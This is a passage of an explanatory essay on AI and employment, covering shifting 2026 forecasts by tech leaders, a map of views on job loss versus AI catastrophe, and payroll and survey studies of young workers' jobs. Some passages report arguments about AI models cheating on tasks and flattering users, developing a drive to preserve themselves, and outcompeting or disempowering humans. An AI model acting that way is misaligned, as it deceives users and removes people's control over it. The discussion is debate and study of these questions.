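In the spring of 2026 several technology leaders began to sound more optimistic about jobs. On 26 May, Sam Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and was "delighted" about it. He had mainly changed his view of the timing, though *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) presents this as a reversal. Altman had expected more entry-level white-collar jobs to have disappeared by then, and he added that this might still happen. In June 2025 he had already predicted that many jobs would disappear and that people would always find new things to do.

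Altman also said he had let AI answer his email and Slack messages, then went back to writing many of the replies himself because people care about dealing with other people. He said this had considerably changed his expectations about jobs. His experience is a small piece of evidence for Imas's argument about human contact, though it comes from someone who is able to spend time on replies.

Amodei's statements changed more than once. In May 2026 he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. He had made the same point in January, but described it as a stage before AI takes over the remaining tasks. In May he left out this pessimistic half of the argument but did not refute it.

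Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* that Amodei returned to the subject of job losses in June, writing that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income. According to ifeng Tech's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026), a Chinese account of a Wall Street Journal report, Amodei said he had issued his warnings to help policymakers and businesses prepare, not because he wanted to be a prophet of doom.

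The change went beyond AI developers. ifeng Tech cites surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon in which the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to cause large job cuts fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that in theory there should be more jobs in future if companies made people more productive faster than they automated their work, but Meta had begun laying off 8,000 people in May.

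One explanation for the new tone is that the evidence had changed executives' minds. Autor suggested that they may have noticed the labour market changing more slowly than they had expected. Altman gave this reason, and American employment data broadly support it. A year without visible disruption is some evidence against a forecast of rapid losses, but much weaker evidence against a forecast that runs until 2030. That may be why Amodei could become more optimistic in May and return to his warning in June.

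Another explanation is money. Rogelberg notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, at valuations of about $1 trillion each. Autor remarked that telling people your great new product will destroy the economy is bad business strategy. Anthropic listed its shares in November, and its filing kept the optimistic message. The filing, as quoted in Scherer's *The AI Jobpocalypse Isn't Nigh* (2026), valued the world's knowledge work at more than $40 trillion in 2025 and described the company's near-term opportunity as making knowledge workers more productive. Scherer takes this to mean that Anthropic thinks its technology could do virtually all of that work.

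Scherer infers more than the quoted words state, but the inference raises a problem for the financial explanation. Investors might pay more for a company that can replace workers than for one that helps them do their jobs. Critics who speak of "doom trolling" suspect that frightening forecasts serve AI companies' interests, and others suspect the same of reassuring ones. Because the same motive could explain either message, it is weak evidence about why the message changed. A coming share sale also doesn't explain why Amodei resumed his warnings in June, or why executives at companies with no AI to sell also came to expect fewer cuts.

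Companies may also have been responding to public anger. Protesters marched against AI in San Francisco in July 2026. ifeng Tech cites a poll by Stanford and Berkeley researchers in which 77% of technology founders wanted the United States to accelerate AI innovation as much as possible, compared with about half of Republicans and 30% of Democrats. In *Clueless AI CEOs Still Baffled Why Everybody’s So Mad About AI*, Wilkins (2026) accuses executives of believing that more cheerful messages can win people over. But more than half of Americans were already very worried about job losses when Amodei made his forecast in 2025, so anger alone does not explain why the tone softened a year later.

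The simplest explanation for why Altman and the surveyed executives changed their views is that the expected job losses had not appeared. This explanation applies to companies whether or not they have shares or AI to sell. Commercial caution probably also affected how the AI companies expressed their new optimism. Amodei's case is different because he never withdrew his claim that AI could eventually cause lasting job loss.

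## How views on jobs cut across views on AI risk

Ana, Ben and Carla are invented, but real people also disagree about whether AI will leave a large part of the workforce permanently without paid work, and whether it could cause a catastrophe, meaning that it kills most people or permanently takes power away from them. Public figures have given every possible pair of answers to these two questions.

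### Four combinations of belief

Geoffrey Hinton worries about both job losses and the dangers of AI. In 2016 he predicted that AI would soon outperform radiologists. In August 2026 he predicted mass unemployment, according to Fore (2026), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says billionaires like Elon Musk are right*. He also argues that intelligent machines could endanger civilisation, as Field notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Amodei has likewise warned about both extinction and lasting job loss.

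Elon Musk is harder to place, though his beliefs alone would put him with Hinton. He has said AI will make work "optional", according to Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. Robertson's *If Elon Musk is right and AI makes jobs extinct* (2026) reports a stronger claim, that within ten years AI and robots will do every mental and physical job much better than any human. That sounds like an accelerationist's hope, but Musk still talks about the danger. In July 2026 an interviewer from The Economist asked whether he still put the risk of AI ending civilisation at 10 to 20%. He did not deny the danger, according to Sina's *AI有20%的概率消灭人类* (2026), and in its headline he advises people not to press the stop button and to enjoy the journey. In September Senator Ted Cruz said Musk had given him the same range, according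 to TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026).

Eliezer Yudkowsky has warned for many years that AI could cause human extinction, but in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013) he thought mass unemployment unlikely. By contrast, Mechanize's founders, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, call the automation of virtually all jobs inevitable and desirable in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). Seven weeks later, in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), they rejected the case that AI will cause human extinction.

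Sacks and Huang have dismissed both fears. The journalist Brian Merchant, who otherwise has little in common with them, has in effect done the same. In *The politics and possibilities of ‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), he says AI will not exterminate humanity but accuses the companies that build it of surveillance and profiteering. He writes in *The real AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) that AI is mostly making workers miserable, not replacing tens of millions of them.

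| | Sees AI as a catastrophic danger | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Expects lasting mass displacement | Hinton, August 2026, reported by Fore; Amodei, January 2026. Fits badly: Musk, July 2026, reported by Sina, because he wants AI to go ahead anyway | Founders of Mechanize, October and November 2025, in two essays by Barnett and colleagues |
| Does not | Yudkowsky, July 2013, though he may have changed his mind since | Sacks, August 2025; Huang, January and May 2026. Fits badly: Merchant, September 2026, because he was describing jobs now, not forecasting |

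Some people who forecast mass job loss can't be classed as "doomers" or "accelerationists" from the forecast alone. The investor Vinod Khosla's 2025 prediction that AI would replace 80% of jobs by 2030 is only about jobs. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Own AI Safety Researcher Warns* (2026), Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, warned in November 2026 that superhuman AI could arrive by the end of 2027 and leave almost everyone permanently unemployable and living on welfare, which implies that people would survive.

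### Yudkowsky's "moderately strong 'No'"

In 2013, American unemployment was still high after the financial crisis, and some people blamed automation. Yudkowsky answered them that year with ordinary economics. If a hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, then 30 units produce 10 of each. If a machine halves the labour in a hot dog, the same 30 units can produce 15 of each, so everyone still has work and there is more to eat. Yudkowsky thought monetary policy, regulation and taxes on low earners were more likely causes of the unemployment.

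For the distant future, Yudkowsky considered a forecast by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson predicted that if machine intelligence rises slowly through the human range, machines will at first make people more productive, and wages will rise. Eventually machines will replace people in so many tasks that wages will fall as fast as the price of computers. Yudkowsky thought this was a plausible result of slow progress, but he didn't expect progress to be slow. Asked whether AI would ever produce mass unemployment, he gave "a moderately strong 'No'".

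He reasoned that AI would become superhuman before it had time to push people out of the economy. Only advanced general AI could take over most human work, and an AI that advanced could probably improve itself until it was far more intelligent than people. Businesses take years to adopt a technology, but that delay would not slow down an AI rewriting its own code. If its makers had designed it badly, it would use the atoms in people's bodies for something else, "after which human unemployment would be zero". If they had designed it well, everyone would live happily.

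The economist Tyler Cowen replied that British workers had waited decades for big wage gains during the Industrial Revolution, which involved no superhuman AI. The journalist Kevin Drum argued in Mother Jones' *The Robot Revolution Will Not Be a Rerun of the Industrial Revolution* (2013), much as Korinek did, that the new jobs would go to machines. Yudkowsky could accept Drum's point, because he disputed only whether machines would do those jobs for long before something much bigger happened.

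There is little evidence about whether Yudkowsky still thinks so. HOLO's *Early AI Doomer Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Still Sounding the Alarm* (2025) quotes him telling Ezra Klein in October 2025 that companies were spending $500 billion on data centres to sell employers $2,000-a-month subscriptions, not to sell $20 subscriptions. He was describing what AI companies are trying to do, not predicting that they will replace most workers before a catastrophe.

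Events since 2013 have weakened part of Yudkowsky's argument. AI that can do a good deal of office work has been on sale for several years and has not yet made itself superhuman, so employers have had time to start cutting jobs. He may still be right that AI will not replace nearly everyone before it becomes dangerous. He also allowed for a milder case, in which AI displaces people and something else in the economy stops them finding new work, but he did not expect it within 15 years, or by 2028.

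### Mechanize's case for full automation

The founders of Mechanize think nobody can prevent full automation. They argue that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, whoever makes them. Two men working independently on different continents discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and two rival telephone designs reached the American patent office on the same day in 1876. In the founders' view, governments have been able to hold back nuclear power only because coal, oil and gas do much the same job, and have not got rid of nuclear weapons because those have no substitute.

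Barnett and colleagues also think that tools that help workers are not a good substitute for AI that replaces them. A cleaner with a better vacuum cleaner can still clean only one room at a time, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms without any workers. The researchers expect such tools to be common at first because AI is limited, but they expect AI to replace workers completely in the end. They welcome this because they think it will bring abundance and medical cures that could greatly extend billions of lives.

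Unlike Andreessen and George, who promise that wages will hold up, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) write in *Life after work* that full automation would make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to survive, and would still leave most people vastly better off. These claims are compatible because wages are only one kind of income. An earlier article, Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, lists dividends, government welfare and charity as others. A person with no savings could rely only on the last two. Whether such people ended up better off would depend on governments and donors, and the essays' argument about inevitable technology gives no reason to think either would be generous.

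Their reply to fears of extinction is aimed at *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI trained by current methods will end up with alien preferences, and that engineers will get only one try at making a superhuman system safe. Barnett and colleagues object that this theory makes no predictions testable on today's models, and that when those models do misbehave, for example by cheating or flattering users, they do so in recognisably human ways. The founders also doubt that AI will jump suddenly from harmless to unstoppable. They expect it to pass through a stage in which it is like Microsoft, too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but unable to take over the world, and in which engineers can find and correct faults. They accept that flattery and cheating on tasks could cause trouble in future systems.

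This reassurance is hard to reconcile with their other argument. Correcting faults takes time and sometimes means delaying a release. If competition is too strong for anyone to delay full automation for long, it will also push companies to release systems before fixing them. Companies have a good commercial reason to fix faults that annoy customers, but a weaker one to look for faults customers never notice.

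Other critics dispute the claim of inevitability. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago argues that people can choose to develop some technologies before others. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit says the founders ignore the possibility that humanity will get better at acting together. Kulveit also calls their programme "speeding up human disempowerment", and so treats the loss of all jobs as a danger in itself.

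### Whether unemployment and catastrophe would arrive together

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, thinks people underestimate how capable AI must be to cause lasting unemployment. If AI replaced America's truck drivers, more than 3 million people would need new jobs and, judging by past experience, would find them. To keep them out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially everything anyone would pay for. Karnofsky's *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI* lists work that might remain, such as caring for people, intricate jobs done by hand and interviewing neighbours for surveys, all of which AI and robots would have to do before low-skilled workers became unemployable.

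Karnofsky doubts that machines able to do everything the least skilled tenth of people can do would take decades more to match scientists and engineers. They might match scientists first, because research needs less dexterity and social contact than many low-paid jobs. AI that could do all of a scientist's work might transform the world, or end human life, before care workers lost their jobs to automation.

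The order in which AI has gained abilities so far gives this some support, since it learned to program long before it could look after anyone. But Karnofsky uses a very strict definition of unemployment, in which a person is unemployable only if nobody would pay for anything they can do. Much weaker AI could make large numbers of people redundant again and again, or push their pay below what they can live on. He treats temporary displacement as part of the normal turnover of jobs, which is reasonable if people catch up between one loss and the next. *And once they take our jobs* argues that temporary and permanent unemployment would be hard to tell apart if AI outpaced retraining, a worry Leicht shares.

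Katja Grace, who leads surveys of AI researchers, rejects the idea that AI unemployment and AI extinction are separate problems. *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (Grace, 2026) starts from the usual argument for extinction, in which people build AI agents that are better than humans at everything and fail to give them the right aims. Those agents could massacre people deliberately, but they could also outcompete them. People normally get what they want by earning wages, investing, making alliances, persuading others and taking part in politics. More capable agents would beat them at all of these and gradually take over their resources and influence.

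Grace expects that if people lost only their wages, the result would be a huge upheaval but probably not extinction. Pensioners, for instance, do no paid work and still have savings and votes. But Grace finds it implausible that people who can no longer compete with machines for any job would keep winning arguments and elections against them. In this account, unemployment is the most visible part of the process. Grace accepts that such unemployment could happen without extinction if AI cared about people in the right way, and that an extremely capable AI could kill everyone without taking their jobs first.

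One reader of the essay objected that total unemployment would not kill everybody. Even if one person owned every AI and stopped all payments to everyone else, the owner and their family would still have plenty to eat. Another reader replied that the owner would survive only if the AI cared at least slightly about what some human wanted, and that nobody knows how to build an AI that does. The objector answered that this changed the subject, because if an AI turned on its owner, its disobedience would cause the extinction, not unemployment.

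The objector is right that job loss alone does not lead to extinction, but the two fears are connected if AI pursues aims of its own, because mass unemployment could then be an early sign that people are losing control. If AI remains obedient, somebody is still in charge even when nobody has a job, and everyone else depends on that person's generosity or on being able to force a better deal. Lin's picture of almost everyone living on welfare depends on whoever holds power being willing to pay for it.

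Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, thinks people will keep an advantage in some work for the foreseeable future, but he wants governments to discuss full automation now because leading developers are already planning for it. He writes that some of these developers would reduce human work to something like a pleasant way of handing out welfare.

### "The missing quadrant"

Narayanan and Kapoor do not fit any cell of the table. They expect AI to change work profoundly without causing a sudden wave of unemployment, and they take its risks seriously but do not treat it as an all-powerful agent. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan set out this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), when they launched STABL, a non-profit research organisation.

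The essay presents its own two-by-two chart. One axis is how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society. The other is how seriously they take the obstacles that even capable AI would face in doing so, such as regulation, professional habits and the slowness of large organisations. Many AI chief executives take the potential seriously and ignore the obstacles. In the opposite corner are people who want to protect existing professions and institutions from disruption. The essay describes the quadrant for people who take both seriously as "missing", though some people do belong in it.

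Kapoor and colleagues approach jobs much as they approach medicine. They agree with sceptics that clinical trials will still take years, so superintelligence would not soon cure nearly all diseases, but they also ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe. On jobs, Narayanan argued in the July 2026 talk that AI as Normal Technology published that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work, but that future jobs would be radically different and people would have to adapt a great deal. He made an exception for a future break in the trend, such as AI beginning to improve itself.

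To reduce danger, they want society to become better at withstanding attacks and accidents, rather than relying mainly on making each model safe. They also point out that some of the industry's strongest critics share its belief that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. Yudkowsky and the founders of Mechanize are opponents who agree on this. Yudkowsky thought slow adoption would not matter once AI could improve itself, and the founders of Mechanize think laws and customs can at most delay full automation.

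Some people want to slow AI down because they take the obstacles seriously, and the chart is less fair to them. Someone may believe that courts, schools and benefit offices need ten years to adapt, and want AI companies to give them that time. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slower change can provide useful time, so they may disagree with such a person mostly about whether slowing AI is the best way to get it.

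### What surveys can and cannot show

Examples of prominent people can show that a combination of views exists, but not how common it is. Measuring that would require a survey that asked the same people about jobs and about catastrophe, then reported how their answers were related. Good data of this kind are lacking for both experts and the public.

Field comes closest, with a survey of 111 researchers and engineers whose answers fell into two groups. Those who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that anyone could switch off a misbehaving system and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. Grace and the objector disagreed on a similar question, so it would be useful to know which group expected more unemployment, but none of the survey's nine statements was about jobs. Only about a tenth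 of the people Field contacted replied, and some of the safety researchers came from a fellowship on AI risk.

By Field's account, roughly 40% of the AI researchers in a much larger survey by AI Impacts put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* reports that AI researchers' median date for the full automation of labour is soon after 2100. Many researchers may therefore think catastrophe is a real possibility while expecting people to have jobs for most of the century. But these figures are for whole groups, so the researchers who fear catastrophe could be the same ones who expect automation early. In a 2026 survey described by the Oman Observer, economists and AI industry insiders had fairly similar expectations for the economy, but the account does not connect those expectations to fears of extinction.

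Separate polls on job losses and AI catastrophe can't show how many people hold both views. If 60% of people expected mass job losses and 40% feared a catastrophe, the share holding both views could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. It would be 24% if the two beliefs were unrelated (0.6 × 0.4). A survey would need to ask each person both questions to measure the overlap.

Individual accounts suggest that worries about job losses and AI risk can grow together. In *The Education of a Doomer*, Borretti (2026) describes going from optimism to extreme concern about AI. He says he changed his mind on subjects including economics and alignment (giving AI the aims its makers intend). He had believed that automation was good and did not cause mass unemployment.

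### Alliances between people who disagree about extinction

People with different fears about AI can support the same restriction. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and the public supports it. The statement lists both "human economic obsolescence" and extinction among its concerns, so people could sign it for either reason. Hinton and Bengio signed, and so did Steve Bannon, who had been warning his podcast audience about mass unemployment.

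In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. Merchant told worried readers that it would not, and he has long accused AI companies of using such warnings to advertise how powerful their products are. But he thinks the fear may help a movement that already opposes data centres, surveillance and automation.

Such alliances are harder to build when one side thinks powerful AI is mostly hype. Kagan-Kans (2026) argues in *The left is missing out on AI* that the left has largely refused to engage seriously with AI and has left the debate to the right. Bernie Sanders is one exception, and his office's report on job losses puts him close to Bannon on this subject.

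Even as allies, people who fear job losses and people who fear extinction may want different laws. A ban on training more powerful models would not help a bookkeeper whose employer is replacing her with software already on the market. A tax on automated jobs might help her, but it would not stop a laboratory from building a dangerous system that replaced no workers. A general slowdown could appeal to both groups, but people who fear extinction would want it to last until someone could show that the next system was safe, while the bookkeeper might need only enough time to find another job.

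## What employment data show about AI so far

American employment records up to mid-2026 show no general loss of jobs to AI. But employment of people in their early twenties has fallen behind in the kinds of work AI can do, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Economists disagree about how much of this shortfall AI has caused. Whether the shortfall is still growing also matters, because it helps distinguish sustained automation from a one-off change.

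### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use anonymised ADP records of 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that appear in the data continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They use task ratings by Eloundou and colleagues to sort occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. They then compare employment with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out.

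Across all ages, employment in the sample grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. By June 2026, employment in this age group was therefore at 89% of its starting level in the more exposed occupations and 110% in the others. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a gap of 19% because 89 is 19% less than 110.

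Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%, because growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the decline in more exposed ones. The gap therefore does not mean that a fifth of young people lost their jobs. Older workers in the exposed occupations had no comparable gap.

The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations did not become more likely to leave or lose their jobs. California is a partial exception. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*, by Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026), follows unemployment insurance claims there. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, it found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among college-educated workers in exposed jobs.

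The effect also seems to depend on how people use AI. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people give its AI model Claude, and whether they hand over the whole task or work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where users mostly hand tasks over. In occupations where users mostly work with Claude, young people's employment did not fall in the same way, and employment of workers over 40 rose slightly. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from textbooks than knowledge gained from experience, which would explain why beginners are affected first.

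### How the estimate has changed

The study's headline figure rose from 13% in the August 2025 version to 16% in November 2025 and 19% in August 2026. The third figure is not directly comparable with the first two, because only the first two are adjusted for changes that affect a whole firm.

| Version | Data up to | Headline figure | Adjusted for firm-wide changes? | Unadjusted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
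| August 2025 | July 2025 | 13% | Yes | 15% |
| November 2025 | September 2025 | 16% | Yes | Not reported |
| August 2026 | June 2026 | 19% | No | 19% |

On the unadjusted measure, the gap grew from 15% to 19% in eleven months. The increase is smaller than the headlines suggest, but the gap did widen, as it would under sustained automation.

The adjusted estimates compare more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so that firm-wide staff cuts do not count as evidence about AI. These estimates have become less stable. Brynjolfsson and colleagues improved how they match jobs to exposure scores, then applied the August 2025 rules for choosing firms to the newer data. The estimated fall for the most exposed fifth of occupations shrank from about 11% to about 5%, too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated fall for the next fifth grew slightly, from about 10% to about 12%. If AI were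 the main cause, the fall should have been at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the next group.

The ADP sample also has a higher share of large firms than the country as a whole, and it leaves out firms founded after the sample begins, so it would miss young people who found exposed jobs at start-ups. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. Young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP data, but only 2 points behind in the survey, which is within the margin of error. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. They disagree most on education, health and public administration. Part of the difference may come from changes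 in how the Census Bureau weights its survey, but the 19% still can't be assumed to apply to the whole economy.

### Government records and other explanations

Employer records held by the government show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, groups workers by industry and state because these records do not include occupations. In the most exposed fifth of these groups, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12.4% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because employers hired fewer of them. Tucker finds the pattern in most sectors. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that for graduates with the most exposed degrees, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries.

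Higher interest rates are one possible explanation other than AI. The Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and employers hire less when borrowing costs more. Tucker estimates that interest rates could account for up to a quarter of the relative fall in young people's employment. In the ADP data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth stays at 18% after adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates.

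AI still does not easily explain the timing of the fall in hiring. Tucker finds that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when the technology could do little office work unaided and few firms had reorganised around it. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review by economists at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), cites two papers in which hiring in exposed occupations began to fall before the release. In a February 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues added more controls and found no statistically clear decline until 2024. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard*, a monthly update of their results, attributes the earlier declines mainly to causes other than AI. By 2024 AI was better and more firms were using it, so an effect from then on is easier to believe.

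Adjusting for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the share of graduates in each occupation, the decline for the most exposed fifth shrinks from 18% to 9%. In a second sample it shrinks from 19% to 6%, which they cannot distinguish from zero. Young graduates may be struggling for other reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be especially good at what colleges teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's effect. The two explanations are hard to separate because graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any of the least exposed occupations.

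Some of the decline is a return to normal after the pandemic. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed, because people could do much of this work from home. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, which was gone by November 2022, but the return to normal doesn't explain the 17 points that came later.

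A general shortage of openings would also hurt young people most, because they are the ones looking for a first job. *Class of 2026* (2026), from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, attributes much of young graduates' difficulty finding work to a low hiring rate. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, report similar relative declines during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–2009, long before generative AI. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues find a similar gap among people aged 18 to 21, and in occupations that employ few graduates.

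AI has probably contributed to the gap, particularly since 2024, because the gap kept growing after interest rates peaked and is largest where people hand whole tasks to AI. But 19% overstates AI's effect if any of the other explanations is even partly right.

### Studies that find little effect

Most studies that include workers of all ages find no clear effect of AI on employment. According to a SIEPR review, unemployment since 2022 has risen by 0.77 percentage points among people whose current or most recent job was in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. The labour market seems to have weakened in general. In a Census Bureau survey cited in the same review, only 5% of firms reported that AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses.

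The Budget Lab at Yale University compares employment in occupations more and less exposed to AI and has found no clear difference. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic reached a similar conclusion about unemployment in March 2026, using a measure of exposure based partly on what people do with Claude. They roughly estimate that they could detect only a rise of at least about one percentage point in unemployment among exposed workers.

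These results do not contradict the early-career gap, because young people are a small part of the workforce. In November 2022, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in the ADP sample. If they held the same share of an exposed occupation, a 19% shortfall among them would lower its total employment by only about 1.4%, which could easily go undetected in a study of all ages. Unemployment figures by occupation also leave out people who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation.

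*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) avoids both problems by studying graduates themselves. It uses the government's monthly household survey for June, July and August 2026, when a new class of graduates was looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not jump compared with earlier summers, and it did not rise significantly compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the conclusion. The result is hard to reconcile with a large and growing effect of AI on new graduates. It is more consistent with graduates taking worse-paid jobs that are less exposed to AI, as *Graduating into Disruption* found, since those graduates are not unemployed.

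Denmark allows a more direct test, because the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard can link workers' reports of using AI to government records of their jobs. SIEPR reports that AI changed the tasks people did and how they spent their time, but had not yet changed their employment, hours or earnings. According to Meng and Chen, early-career employment has declined in Denmark too, but the decline is not concentrated in workplaces that encourage staff to use AI. That is good evidence that something other than AI caused much of the Danish decline, but weaker evidence about the United States, where firms can dismiss workers more easily and may respond differently. Comparing workplaces this way could also miss employers who hire fewer beginners because they expect AI to improve, whether or not their staff already use it.

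### Firms that spend heavily on AI

Researchers can also look for an effect by comparing firms that buy AI with firms that do not. Ramp, which manages business spending, and the workforce-data company Revelio Labs made this comparison in June 2026. They found that employment grew by about 10% in the two years after firms adopted AI. SIEPR notes that the firms spending most per employee drove the result.

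Successful firms are the most likely to buy AI, so optimists can't be sure this is evidence of the productivity effect. A software company that has just won several large customers can afford both new tools and new staff, and would have hired people even without the tools. Ramp's customers are also unusual. More than half pay for AI, compared with about 20% of firms in the Census Bureau's survey, and technology firms are overrepresented.

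Brynjolfsson and colleagues list other difficulties with this kind of comparison. One is that a company planning to introduce AI next year might stop hiring this year, which would make its employment after adoption look healthier than it should. Another is that an adopter may grow by taking customers from its rivals. If one accounting firm hires 10 people while two competitors lose 6 each, a study of adopters would include only the gain of 10, although the industry has lost 2 jobs. The Ramp result is reasonable evidence that buying AI does not usually lead to immediate cuts, but it does not show that AI creates jobs overall.

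### What the studies cannot rule out

A study that finds no effect on employment is reassuring only if it could have detected one. Meng and Chen tested whether an effect would be detectable by asking what the data would look like if every hour workers save with AI had turned into lost employment.

In surveys covering late 2024 to mid-2026, American workers reported using generative AI for 4.1 to 6.3% of their hours and said it saved them 1.4 to 2.2% of their hours. For the period the study examines, that is 0.36 hours, or about 22 minutes, saved for each hour of use. If employers used all of the saved time to cut staff, an occupation that used AI for 10% of its hours would have about 3.6% fewer workers than it would have had without AI. The benchmark for this extreme case is therefore 0.36.

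Meng and Chen then repeated the Budget Lab's comparison with data from the household survey. Between early 2022 and early 2026, employment grew about 1.3% more in the more exposed occupations than in the less exposed ones, so their best estimate shows no loss. But the survey covers fairly few people in each occupation, and the margin of error runs from about 5% less growth to about 8% more. By their figures, turning all the saved time into lost employment would have left the exposed occupations about 4.5% behind, which is within that range. Measured in the same way as the benchmark, the largest loss compatible with the data is 0.39, slightly above the benchmark's 0.36.

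The studies therefore cannot rule out that AI has already eliminated as many jobs as the time it saves would allow, or that it has created jobs. The time saved, 2.2% of working hours, is roughly the work of 3.6 million Americans.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Workers report their time savings accurately, and those in the AI surveys resemble those in the employment data.
- An hour of AI use has the same effect on employment in every occupation.
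- Time spent using AI rises in proportion to an occupation's exposure score.
- Without AI, employment in the two groups of occupations would have followed similar paths.
- AI does not affect jobs in the less exposed group, for example because displaced workers move into it.

The third assumption matters a great deal because the two numbers are so close. If the difference in AI use between the groups were just over 10% larger than the scores imply, the data would rule out the extreme case. The result also depends on the method. In an earlier finding by Meng and Chen, one version of the test ruled out the extreme case, but that finding disappeared when they increased the number of random resamples from 499 to nearly 2 million. They also made several of their choices after seeing the results. A similar test based on another published comparison leaves more room for losses, with an upper limit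 of 0.45 against a benchmark of 0.35.

The Danish results seem more informative. In a separate rough calculation, Meng and Chen find that job losses in Denmark could account for at most about two-fifths of the time saved. The calculation rests on further assumptions, including that people whose employers persuaded them to use AI save as much time as other users.

The American test would be more decisive if people used AI more. If they used it for twice as many hours and saved time at the same rate, and employers turned all the saved time into job cuts, the exposed occupations would fall about 9% behind, well outside today's margin of error. A finding of no effect could be much more informative in 2028 than in 2026.

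### Whether the losses are continuing

The early-career gap has kept widening, but it has not accelerated. It reached 15% in 32 months, averaging nearly half a percentage point a month, and then grew by about a third of a point a month up to June 2026. In *No Widespread Displacement*, a summary of their revised study, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) write that they do not know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

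A gap can also keep widening after a single cut in hiring. Suppose a company employs 100 young people, and each quarter a fifth of them leave and it hires 20 more. It then permanently cuts hiring to an average of 17.6 a quarter. Its young workforce falls to about 98 after one quarter, 93 after a year and 89 after ten quarters, and eventually settles at 88. By then the company is again hiring a fifth of its young workforce each quarter, though that is fewer people than before. Tucker similarly found that the hiring rate had largely returned to normal by early 2025 because employers had fewer young workers.

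The ADP figures fit this explanation less well. If 4% of young workers leave their jobs or turn 26 each month, a single cut in hiring in November 2022 that led to a 15% gap by July 2025 would have led to a gap of about 17% by June 2026, rather than the 19% in the ADP figures. The difference is small and the 4% is an assumption, but it suggests that employers cut hiring further after November 2022.

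The most recent year is harder to interpret. Stanford Digital Economy Lab gives yearly changes in employment for workers aged 22 to 25, in figures updated in July 2026:

| | Average per year since November 2022 | Most recent year |
|---|---|---|
| Women, most exposed fifth | −4.5% | −5.4% |
| Women, least exposed fifth | +1.3% | −3.6% |
| Men, most exposed fifth | −2.5% | −3.1% |
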